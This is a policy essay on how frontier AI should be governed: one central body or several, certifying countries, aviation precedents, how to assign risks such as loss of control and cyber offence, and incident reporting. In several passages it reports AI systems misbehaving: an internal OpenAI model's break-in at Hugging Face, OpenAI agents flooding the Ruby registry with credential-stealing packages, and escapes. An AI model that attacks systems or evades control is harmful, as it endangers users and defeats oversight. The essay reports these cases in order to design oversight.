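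China appears more willing than the United States to accept international oversight. It does not oppose oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), but it did not sign the call either. It is unclear how much intrusion China would accept, and international inspectors are unlikely to ask for access to a Chinese laboratory while the United States refuses to take part.

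The EU is the strongest supporter of the three, but the Commission president's signature does not represent the position of every member state. Leaders of eight of the 27 signed at the launch. France was not among them, although it organised the Security Council meeting. The EU would probably have to change little at home, because the AI Act already requires much of what the call proposes for companies. The EU also has few frontier developers to protect and many people who use foreign models.

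In a somewhat different proposal, President Macron told the General Assembly that he wants every region to have its own computing power and models, and to be able to audit AI systems itself. Regional testers could supply an international body with evidence and check its work, as Landau's argument for redundancy suggests, but they would also compete with it for the same few experts.

### One central body or several

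In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp drew on the history of international bodies in other fields. They found two main advantages in a single organisation. It can have enough political power to influence other institutions, and it costs less to run and take part in. A small country can send a delegation to one organisation but may not be able to staff several sets of talks on the same subject, so fragmentation tends to favour rich countries.

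A central body can be slow and brittle. Large international negotiations can take years. The first round of talks under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade took less than a year in 1947, but the Uruguay Round ran from 1986 to 1994. An AI treaty that took seven years to negotiate would set rules for obsolete models. If a powerful member captured the central body, or the body misread the technology, no other institution could take over.

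An international body also faces a trade-off between membership and strictness, because strict rules keep some countries from joining. The Manchester Compact is intended for a forum that includes both AI powers, so it may be limited to broad principles. A smaller group could require tests and inspections, but it would have few developers to inspect without the countries where the leading ones work. The trade-off is especially difficult for containing dangerous models, a weakest-link good, because one lax host country can undo the work of the rest.

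Other effects of centralization depend on the design. When there are several bodies, a government can choose the most lenient one, which Cihon, Maas and Kemp call forum shopping. A central body could prevent this, but being able to use another forum can also help. When talks on landmines stalled in a UN forum in the 1990s, a group of countries negotiated a ban outside it, and most of the world eventually joined.

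*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised? Design Lessons from History* (2020) concludes that a well-designed central body covering a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but that locking in a bad one could be worse than fragmentation. It expected fragmentation to persist for a while and advised watching whether the separate institutions would organise themselves. The evidence on this from autumn 2026 is mixed. The Paris signatories chose to build on the existing network, and the Finnish and Norwegian call asks UN members to build on existing international mechanisms. But Bengio still had to ask for a common definition of an incident, and without one, reports from different countries will be hard to combine.

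### Certifying countries instead of companies

Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues propose a central body with a limited job in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). Their International AI Organization would certify countries and leave the companies to national regulators. It would work in four steps:

1. Countries agree on minimum standards for overseeing AI.
2. The organisation checks whether a country's laws and regulators meet them, and certifies the country if they do.
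3. Certified countries refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified ones.
4. They also stop exporting important inputs, such as specialised chips, to uncertified countries.

Certification could require a country to adopt both trade restrictions. Companies in a country that refused to regulate would then lose customers and suppliers, which would give them a reason to press their government to change.

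Suppose a German firm builds a triage tool on a model from an uncertified country. Other certified countries would have to reject the tool even if it worked well and Germany supervised the firm properly. The firm could switch to a model from a certified country. The international organisation would inspect only regulators, so it would never need to see the model's weights or the firm's trade secrets. It should therefore be cheaper to run than a body that inspected every developer, and easier for governments to accept.

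The restrictions depend on knowing which model a product contains. Cen and colleagues found that companies can access models through intermediaries, so customs officers and market inspectors would often have to rely on the supplier to tell them which model it is. A register of the model behind each product would help with these inspections, as it would in hospitals.

The treatment of companies is harder to defend. If the United States refused to take part, American developers would lose access to certified markets however well they behaved, including OpenAI and Anthropic, whose chief executives have asked for common standards. The proposal also assumes that other countries can manage without the excluded models. If a certified country's hospitals and banks already rely on American models, an import ban would hurt them immediately, while the safety benefit might take years. A body could reduce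 this problem by letting companies apply individually when their home country stayed out, but it would then need testers and access to the companies' models, which the original proposal avoids.

Trade pressure of this kind has worked without a strong treaty. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering, publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks elsewhere are more cautious with customers from those countries. South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, which all signed the Finnish and Norwegian call, carried out reforms to get off its "grey list". But the United States helped found the task force and has backed it with its financial power. An AI body without American support would be applying such pressure to the largest supplier.

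### How aviation certifies countries

Aviation is the best-established example of oversight that relies on national regulators. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries set common minimum standards through the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. Each country then certifies its own aircraft, airlines and pilots. Article 33 requires other countries to recognise those certificates if the issuing country's requirements meet the minimum standards, so an airliner does not need a separate design inspection in each country where it lands.

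Since 1999, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has audited the national regulators that issue aviation certificates. It checks areas such as aviation law, pilot licensing, airworthiness and accident investigation, and publishes how far each country meets the requirements. ICAO cannot fine a country or ground its airlines. It warns the other members about serious weaknesses, and they decide how to respond.

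In 2015, after an ICAO audit found serious weaknesses in Thailand's regulator, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the US aviation regulator downgraded Thailand. Thailand set up a new regulator, and ICAO lifted its warning in 2017. The pressure came from other countries, which could restrict Thai airlines because they controlled their own airports.

An international AI body modelled on aviation oversight would need standards detailed enough to audit against, and AI does not have them yet. Aviation regulators can also learn from decades of accident investigations. The body's auditors could check whether a country has a regulator with trained staff, access to AI models and a working incident system, but they would have more trouble judging whether that regulator's decisions were right.

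### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can go wrong when a regulator that other countries trust makes a serious mistake. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft in 2017 after leaving many of the checks to Boeing's own employees. A new automatic system could push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor, and Boeing had left the system out of the pilots' manuals. Other countries largely relied on the American certificate. Two MAX crashes, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killed 346 people.

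The first crash did not lead to a general grounding. After the second, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March, and Britain and the EU followed on 12 March. The FAA still saw no basis for grounding it that day, but the United States grounded it on 13 March.

ICAO's audits could not have prevented this. They test whether a country has a sound oversight system, and the United States had long scored well, but such audits give little information about a single bad decision on one product. An AI body that certified the United States or China might likewise fail to notice that the country's regulator had come to rely too much on its largest company's own tests.

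Most regulators acted on the Boeing 737 MAX only after a second crash, even though investigators were already examining the first. Passengers outside the United States had some protection because their governments had kept the right to close their airspace without proving the FAA wrong or waiting for an international vote. An AI agreement with mutual recognition would need the same exception, and a duty to share incident reports so that other countries know when to use it.

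Other regulators were slow to trust the FAA again. The FAA cleared the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020, but the EU's regulator carried out its own review and did not clear it until January 2021. Chinese airlines did not resume MAX flights until January 2023. A regulator's failure can therefore bring back the duplicate checks that mutual recognition was meant to remove.

Regulators can ground an aircraft because it has to be physically somewhere, but an AI agent can attack a company from abroad without permission to enter the country. Aviation is therefore a good precedent for regulating services and products that companies sell openly, but a poor one for internal tests and models that anyone can download.

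### Acting without the leading countries

An international body without the United States and China could still test every model with publicly downloadable weights, including many of the leading Chinese ones. It could examine other models through the same access as paying customers. It could collect incident reports from the places where harm occurs, and so detect a pattern across Australia, France and Kenya even if the developer did not report it. It could also lend testers to countries that have none.

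An international AI safety body could not see an unreleased model, inspect a training run or check how a company isolates its hacking tests unless the developer volunteered access. Some developers might, given what OpenAI and Anthropic promised in Paris, but their governments could stop them. The United States could probably use export controls, as it did with Fable 5, to keep an unreleased model away from an international tester.

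Members could pressure developers by jointly setting conditions for market access. The EU already imposes duties on developers that offer models in its market, and it would have more leverage if Canada, Australia, Singapore and others made the same demands at the same time. A developer might then give independent testers access before release to avoid losing all those customers. Each member would have to pass its own law, so the international body would supply the common standard and the test results while national regulators issued the orders. This pressure would not reach a company that kept a dangerous model for its own use.

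Limits on chip exports could, in theory, reach such a company. The Netherlands, which signed the Finnish and Norwegian call, is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But nobody has proposed withholding these machines to force the United States into an AI treaty. The United States could retaliate in trade or defence, and the chips already in its data centres would keep running.

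## Which risks belong at which level

No international body can yet order a developer to do anything, so the EU and national governments have to deal even with the AI risks that a world authority would be best placed to handle. How much of the work they can leave to states or sector regulators depends on the risk.

The EU's code of practice for models, the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), offers a starting list. Companies that sign it must always assess their most powerful models for four systemic risks:

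- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm: a model could make an attack with such weapons much easier or deadlier, or contribute to an accident.
- Loss of control: people could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence: a model could enable large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.
- Harmful manipulation: a model could distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

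Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the code's examples include threats to economic security, discrimination and non-consensual sexual images. But a risk counts as systemic only if it comes specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely through products built on those models. A hospital that sets up its triage tool badly or a small site that makes fake nudes with an old image model does not create a systemic risk. Medical error, financial instability, discrimination in decisions about individuals and sexual deepfakes therefore need separate treatment.

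For each of the eight risks, the table applies the same five questions: whether the harm crosses borders, whether one evaluation serves everyone, whether local needs differ, who has the knowledge, and what happens if the responsible authority fails. "Model regulator" means whichever body has power over model developers, such as the AI Office in the EU. Rules, testing and enforcement have separate columns because the answers often differ between them. The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* similarly separates the roles, with elected leaders deciding how much risk to tolerate and technical bodies testing the models.

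| Risk | Rules | Testing | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm | EU or US federal law, with an international minimum if countries agree on one | Testing institutes with access to classified knowledge | Model regulator; police and authorities that control dangerous materials |
| Loss of control | EU or US federal law, with an international minimum if countries agree on one | Testing institutes, inside the developer and before release | Model regulator, with power to stop a test or training run |
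| Cyber offence | EU or US federal law for models; sector rules for hospitals, banks and power companies | Testing institutes and security agencies for models; sector regulators for defences | Model regulator for developers; sector regulators for operators; police for attackers |
| Harmful manipulation | EU or US federal law on what developers must measure; national or state law on elections and speech | Shared methods, repeated in each language | Model regulator for developers; election and media authorities for campaigns |
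| Medical error | Medical device law | Medical regulator for the product; testing institutes for the model | Medical regulator |
| Financial instability | Financial law, coordinated internationally | Financial supervisors, with data from many firms | Financial supervisors, for firms and their critical suppliers |
| Discrimination | Equality law and sector law | The lender's or employer's regulator, with data on real applicants | The same regulator, and the courts |
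| Sexual deepfakes | National or EU ban | Any online regulator | Online or AI regulator for the service; police for users |

### Weapons and loss of control

Instructions for making a nerve agent are as usable in one country as in another, and no government wants its residents to have them. One thorough test of whether a model provides them is therefore enough for every country. Few people can run that test, because the tester has to know which steps would defeat an amateur, and much of that knowledge is secret. A mistake could kill thousands. These reasons favour testing at the highest level, but governments will not share weapons secrets with a body of nearly 200 members. National institutes therefore have to do the testing, and the AI Office would need help from member states that hold such knowledge.

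Such an attack faces barriers besides a model regulator. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* points out that weapons control has long relied on treaties and on restricting materials, and that an attacker still needs practical abilities that a model cannot supply. Specialised models may also need different rules from general-purpose ones. Researchers once asked a drug-discovery system for the most toxic molecules it could find, and it proposed more than 40,000. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, leave such systems to more targeted laws, because anyone who builds one for that purpose can foresee the harm.

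Loss of control also threatens people across borders, but most of the evidence is on the developer's computers. According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI's Sol model also took part, but it came out publicly on 9 July, when the incident was already under way. Rules that cover only models on the market could therefore miss the model most responsible.

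Only the developer's home country can send officials into the developer's offices without asking another government, so that country has to be able to stop a test. But the bank examinations suggest that its government also has the strongest reason to protect the company. Other countries therefore need incident reports and control over their own markets as a backup, although neither could have stopped the July test while it was running.

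### Risks for existing regulators

Most errors with medical AI tools depend on the patients, the staff and how the hospital uses the tool. A national or EU medical regulator should therefore lead oversight, but it needs a testing institute to find out whether an error comes from the underlying model.

The software firm that adapts the model is harder to place. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) compares regulating such firms directly with making the original developer guard against risky changes. Direct regulation lets officials act against a dangerous modification, but the firm may not know enough about the model to find the problem. The original developer knows the model but cannot predict everything its customers will do with it. For the triage tool, the medical regulator already supervises the firm, so direct regulation adds little burden. A firm that removes a model's safeguards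 against making weapons may have no sectoral regulator, so the model regulator should have power over it.

Discrimination depends even more on the setting. A model might give lower scores to older job applicants, but whether an employer using it breaks the law depends on the job, the other applicants and the exceptions that national law allows. A rejected applicant rarely sees how the software scored everyone else, so the regulator must be able to demand that data from the employer. Central testing would still help if many employers used the model, because it could show regulators where to look.

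Financial instability crosses borders as easily as a dangerous model does, but only supervisors with data from many firms can see some of its causes, such as trading programs that react to one another. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) reports that Britain already treats heavy dependence on a few AI suppliers as a systemic concern, and that the FCA intends to rely on its existing resilience rules instead of writing new ones for AI.

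Financial supervisors may still need a regulator for AI models. The Next Web's *A senior FCA official says Britain should weigh regulating AI models directly* reports the official's concern that more than a quarter of British consumers trust chatbots for financial advice, often without realising that the usual protections don't apply. Regulators may also lack power over foreign suppliers. Reed and colleagues warn that a foreign supplier's government may object to British regulation, and that several countries might impose contradictory demands on the same supplier. Cooperation with the supplier's home regulator should work if that regulator has similar rules, but American model developers do not yet face such rules at home.

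Regulating sexual deepfakes takes little rare expertise, since a regulator can often test an image tool with an ordinary account. Few governments defend using AI to undress people in images without their consent. The images spread across borders, but any authority that can reach the service can reduce the harm, so there is less reason to wait for a higher-level regulator to act. The Grok case showed that several authorities can usefully act at once when their powers differ. Small sites based in countries whose authorities do little are still hard to regulate, and for those a power to restrict access matters more than another rule.

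### Cyber offence

Cyber offence is difficult to assign to one level because a model's hacking ability is the same everywhere, while the damage depends on what it attacks. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, in April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems without human help. Defenders can use the same ability to find and repair flaws in their own systems, so someone has to decide who gets the model first. A hospital or banking regulator would see only what is at stake in its own sector.

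Suppose a testing institute finds that a new model can break into software that both banks and hospitals use, and the software's maker issues a fix the same day. Banks install the fix within five days. Hospitals need 40, because they can't restart intensive care equipment at any time. If the developer releases the model after a 30-day review, banks will be safe but some hospitals will be exposed for ten days. The model regulator can delay the release or limit it to trusted users, but only the health authorities know that hospitals need longer. They can also help hospitals install the fix faster.

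Neither regulator can solve the problem alone, so the model regulator should have to consult the regulators of critical sectors before a release. The security agency may not want to reveal the flaw to so many officials, but it could ask, without describing the flaw, how quickly hospitals can install an urgent repair. Once somebody publishes a model with similar abilities for anyone to download, controlling access to the first one achieves little, and the sectors have to rely mainly on their own defences.

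### Harmful manipulation

Governments disagree about whether to regulate manipulation. CSIS compared nine sets of rules and proposals for frontier AI and found that all the American state bills cover weapons and cyberattacks, while the EU also covers large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. Part of the reason is probably that the United States gives political speech unusually strong protection. A message that one country's courts would call manipulative may be ordinary campaigning in another.

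Testers can measure how persuasive a model is without settling that dispute. They could have volunteers discuss a policy with the model, record how far their opinions move, and compare that with the change after a conversation with a person. They would have to repeat the test in several languages and countries, because an argument that persuades Danish voters may not persuade Brazilian ones. An international network could agree on the method so that the results were comparable. A model regulator could then require developers to run the test and report large increases in persuasive power.

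Decisions about which uses to forbid should stay closer to voters. The EU bans AI systems that use harmful manipulation or exploit people's vulnerabilities, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, and its members share enough law and courts to enforce the ban. A worldwide ban would have to satisfy governments that treat criticism as manipulation. A broad definition of manipulation could lead to something like China's filing system, which judges chatbots partly by whether their answers fit official values. National authorities can also abuse this power, so independent election bodies and courts are better placed to use it than ministries.

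Foreign influence campaigns are the most promising area for agreement between governments, because many that disagree about domestic speech object to these campaigns, although some also run them. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would make manipulation part of federal oversight and singles out influence operations directed by foreign states.

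### The case for a central frontier regulator

Anderljung and colleagues set out the early case for a central regulator in 2023. They described three problems with the most capable models: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse after release, and the abilities can spread quickly through copying or theft. A regulator that waits for harm in a hospital or bank would therefore act too late. They proposed common safety standards, registration and reporting to show officials what companies are building, and enforcement through a supervisory authority or licences. The 24 authors included people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which the proposal would regulate.

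Later proposals shifted the focus from models to companies. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that frontier laws should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. The July break-in strengthens this case, because rules for a company also cover models it hasn't released. However, a small company with a dangerous model might escape such laws.

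The 2026 ARI plan would cover companies that have trained or started training a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for the automation of AI research and for four other risks similar to those in the EU code. Government examiners would test the models and inspect the companies, much as Federal Reserve staff continuously supervise the largest American banks. States could set stricter rules, and the scheme would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

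Officials could also stop a model's training or use in an emergency. Their order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence that severe harm was happening or imminent. This would let the government act before a hearing, unlike the bill that Anthropic circulated. It would also protect companies better than the improvised use of export controls against Anthropic did.

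The plan's approach to outside auditors may be its most useful part. Once there are enough qualified auditors, the government and an auditor chosen by the company would both examine the company for each risk. In a final phase, two private auditors would do this, one of them chosen by the government, though the government would still carry out a share of the examinations itself. Regulators could then compare two examiners' judgements of the same company, as economists did with state and federal bank examiners. Because there are so few companies, it might still take years to tell whether an auditor is lenient or has just been unlucky.

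Another version would give the industry a larger role. On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which brokerage firms fund and the US securities regulator supervises. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of using them in the United States. Claims Journal (2026) reported that the White House was considering a similar plan. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that existing agencies are poorly equipped to judge these risks but cautions against copying FINRA.

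Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare industry funding for safety standards with the fees that credit-rating agencies took from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. They want money from outside the industry to pay for writing the standards, with company money limited to shared testing tools. They also expect allies to distrust an American industry body, so they would reserve seats on it for allied governments. That would give Europe or Japan some say over standards likely to affect them anyway, without waiting for a treaty.

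Companies may support a central regulator partly because it could replace state laws. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* would focus on the gravest risks and avoid unnecessary barriers for smaller developers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* objects that OpenAI's proposal describes preemption in much more detail than the tests, the danger thresholds and the bodies that would assess companies. Congress could avoid giving up state laws for an unfinished regulator by creating the regulator first and deciding about state laws once it works.

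A new regulator would know less than the companies it oversees. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend in *From Principles to Rules* that regulators start with broad principles, watch closely how developers apply them, and add specific rules as officials learn. They assume that regulators are better at judging whether a company's precautions are adequate than at prescribing them in detail. Judging a few companies closely is easier for one well-staffed body than for dozens of small ones.

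### The case for sector regulators

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* gives the most developed argument against making models the main target. A model that writes children's stories, legal documents and computer code creates a different problem in each use. Rules that cover all these uses have to leave out the details that cause the harm, and end up "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". Test scores for the model alone are also poor predictors of what will happen once a hospital or employer has adapted it and built procedures around it.

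Rules that target a particular technology can also push companies towards alternatives that are no safer. The paper gives the example of EU rules on genetically modified crops, which targeted plants altered with recombinant DNA. Seed companies turned instead to causing random mutations with chemicals and radiation, which may be at least as risky. A law that applies only above a certain amount of training computation could similarly give companies an incentive to reach the same dangerous ability with less computation.

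Even so, the paper allows rules about a technology if rules that ignore the technology would be impractical, if the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and if the benefits exceed the costs. Help with biological weapons meets these conditions, because punishing someone after an epidemic is not enough. Credit scoring fails the first condition, since lending law can forbid discrimination whatever software the bank uses. The best case for sector regulation therefore also supports a model regulator for a short list of risks.

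Sector regulators also have working relationships that a new body would take years to build. Schwab and colleagues found that 25 of the 101 instruments in their survey of middle powers govern a single sector, and that these contain 97 of the 382 provisions. A financial regulator already knows its licensed firms and inspects them routinely, so even its non-binding guidance has weight. Chile's consumer agency recommended that chatbots identify themselves as AI. Companies resisted at first, but an expert told the researchers that chatbots on commercial sites now do so.

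The White House took the sectoral side in March 2026, when it told Congress in its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) not to create a federal rulemaking body for AI. Four months later it was reviewing the FINRA-style plan. The two positions are compatible if the new body belongs to the industry, but the change suggests that existing agencies seemed insufficient once models such as Mythos appeared.

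According to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), regulators can fit rules to their sectors only if they have suitable authority and resources. Bill Gates warned in August that separate regulators may miss risks that span several sectors (Howse, 2026, *Gates's call for AI coordination tests UK's sector-led model*). A regulator for AI models could also reduce paperwork. Ritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that several British regulators now solve the same problem in different ways, and that one rule about the model's design could replace some of their rules. The argument is convincing for a flaw that only the developer can fix, but less so for how a hospital trains its nurses.

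### The case for sharing authority

People who favour shared authority point out that nobody controls the whole supply chain. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes several partly independent centres of authority that watch one another, including regulators, developers, government purchasers and large investors. A pension fund can ask who in a company has the power to stop a release, and a health ministry can refuse to buy from a supplier that won't answer. These measures can work before a law exists. But a developer that sells little to governments can ignore the health ministry, and investors may prefer a fast release.

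*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would build the layers in stages. Countries would first require risk assessments before large training runs, then better security, and later usage reports and audits of data centres. An international agency, named after the UN's nuclear inspectorate, would grow out of the existing network of testing institutes and move from running evaluations to monitoring compliance and trying out inspections. This order is sensible because national rules would already require companies to produce the records that international inspectors would check. The inspection stage would still depend on the United States and China.

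Sharing authority can also leave nobody in charge. *Regulating AI Agents* calls this the "many-hands problem": responsibility for a risk is spread over so many organisations that none of them manages it. If a hospital connects an AI agent to its records and the agent causes harm, the developer can blame the connection and the hospital can blame the model. The table at the start of this section also shares authority between bodies, but it names one as responsible for each task. This is meant to avoid the problem, but it only works if the bodies exchange what they know.

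### Linking the levels

The table compares five ways to do this. Most of the evidence comes from fields other than AI.

| Link | Failure it should prevent | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| Lead authority | Several regulators reaching conflicting decisions about one company | In privacy cases, the authorities reached common decisions, but often after years and only once others had corrected weak drafts |
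| Request with a deadline for reply | Cases stalling between authorities | The AI Act's deadlines are too new to judge, and new privacy deadlines cover only cases from April 2027 |
| Shared incident reports | A warning never reaching the regulator that needs it | OpenAI reported one serious incident to the AI Office and left out another |
| Seconded staff | Gaps in expertise and loss of local knowledge | In mixed teams supervising German banks, more local staff went with more lenient treatment |
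| Central testing service | Every sector regulator needing its own model testers | Britain's AI Security Institute finds faults in models, but there is little evidence on how sector regulators use its results |

A lead authority suits cases that one decision can settle and where delay does limited damage, such as a dispute over a company's records. It works poorly for a dangerous model unless other authorities can temporarily ban it. The EU avoided this problem for models by giving the Commission sole power over them. A reply deadline is less burdensome and worth having everywhere, but it guarantees only an answer, and if the answer is a refusal, the product stays on the market.

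Incident reports have the widest support. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) asked 76 experts in fields including AI safety, critical infrastructure and discrimination to assess 27 measures. Safety incident reports and security information sharing were among the three that stood out. The survey gathered opinions and did not measure harm prevented, but the experts study quite different risks.

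OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, according to LawAI, but LawAI doesn't say when, so Brando Benifei may still be right that the EU first learned of it from a blog post. OpenAI did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded the Ruby programming language's registry with hundreds of packages, some designed to steal users' credentials. LawAI attributes part of the uncertainty about reporting to the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which lawmakers wrote for finished AI systems. The category that might cover a cyberattack is "serious harm to property", which lawyers usually read as damage to physical objects.

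The Commission's guidelines and the code of practice fill the gap by including serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither binds a court. Under the code, a signatory has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. According to *EU AI Act 2026* (Karray, 2026), reports about high-risk systems are not compulsory yet because the EU's postponement of the high-risk rules also covers them. Hospitals therefore have a much less developed route for reporting to the AI Office than model developers do.

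A report made to one authority also needs to reach others who can act on it. The AI Act allows EU regulators to share information with American ones. California's emergency office may pass reports to the federal government, other state agencies and arguably other states, but not to other developers with the same weakness. LawAI wants California to require reports of escapes and attacks even when no one is hurt, and to include near misses. It also suggests copying aviation, where people who report a mistake can receive some protection from penalties. That could encourage honesty, but a company should not avoid punishment for a reckless test merely because it reported the result.

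Seconded staff bring knowledge that reports leave out. A medical inspector who spends a year at a testing institute learns what to ask about a model, and the institute learns how nurses use triage tools. The German bank evidence suggests that staff also bring their home authority's habits, so they should not decide cases about companies from their own country. Nguyen and colleagues would let frontier companies lend engineers to build shared testing tools, with rules on conflicts of interest. Those engineers should not judge their employer's models.

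The central testing service would help most with medical error, discrimination and cyber offence, where a sector regulator has the authority to act but cannot examine the model. Reed and colleagues suggest that the necessary expertise may exist only inside the major AI companies, in which case regulators would have to make the companies do the analysis. The AI Security Institute is evidence that governments can hire some people with that expertise. To serve other regulators, such an institute would need legal access to the models and a duty to answer the regulators' questions.

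Secrecy is the main obstacle, and Nguyen and colleagues offer a practical way to deal with it by dividing results into public ratings, findings for the developer alone and classified details. In the hospital example, the health regulator could ask for more time without knowing the details of the flaw, as long as it received a rating before the release date showing that the new model could break into common hospital software.
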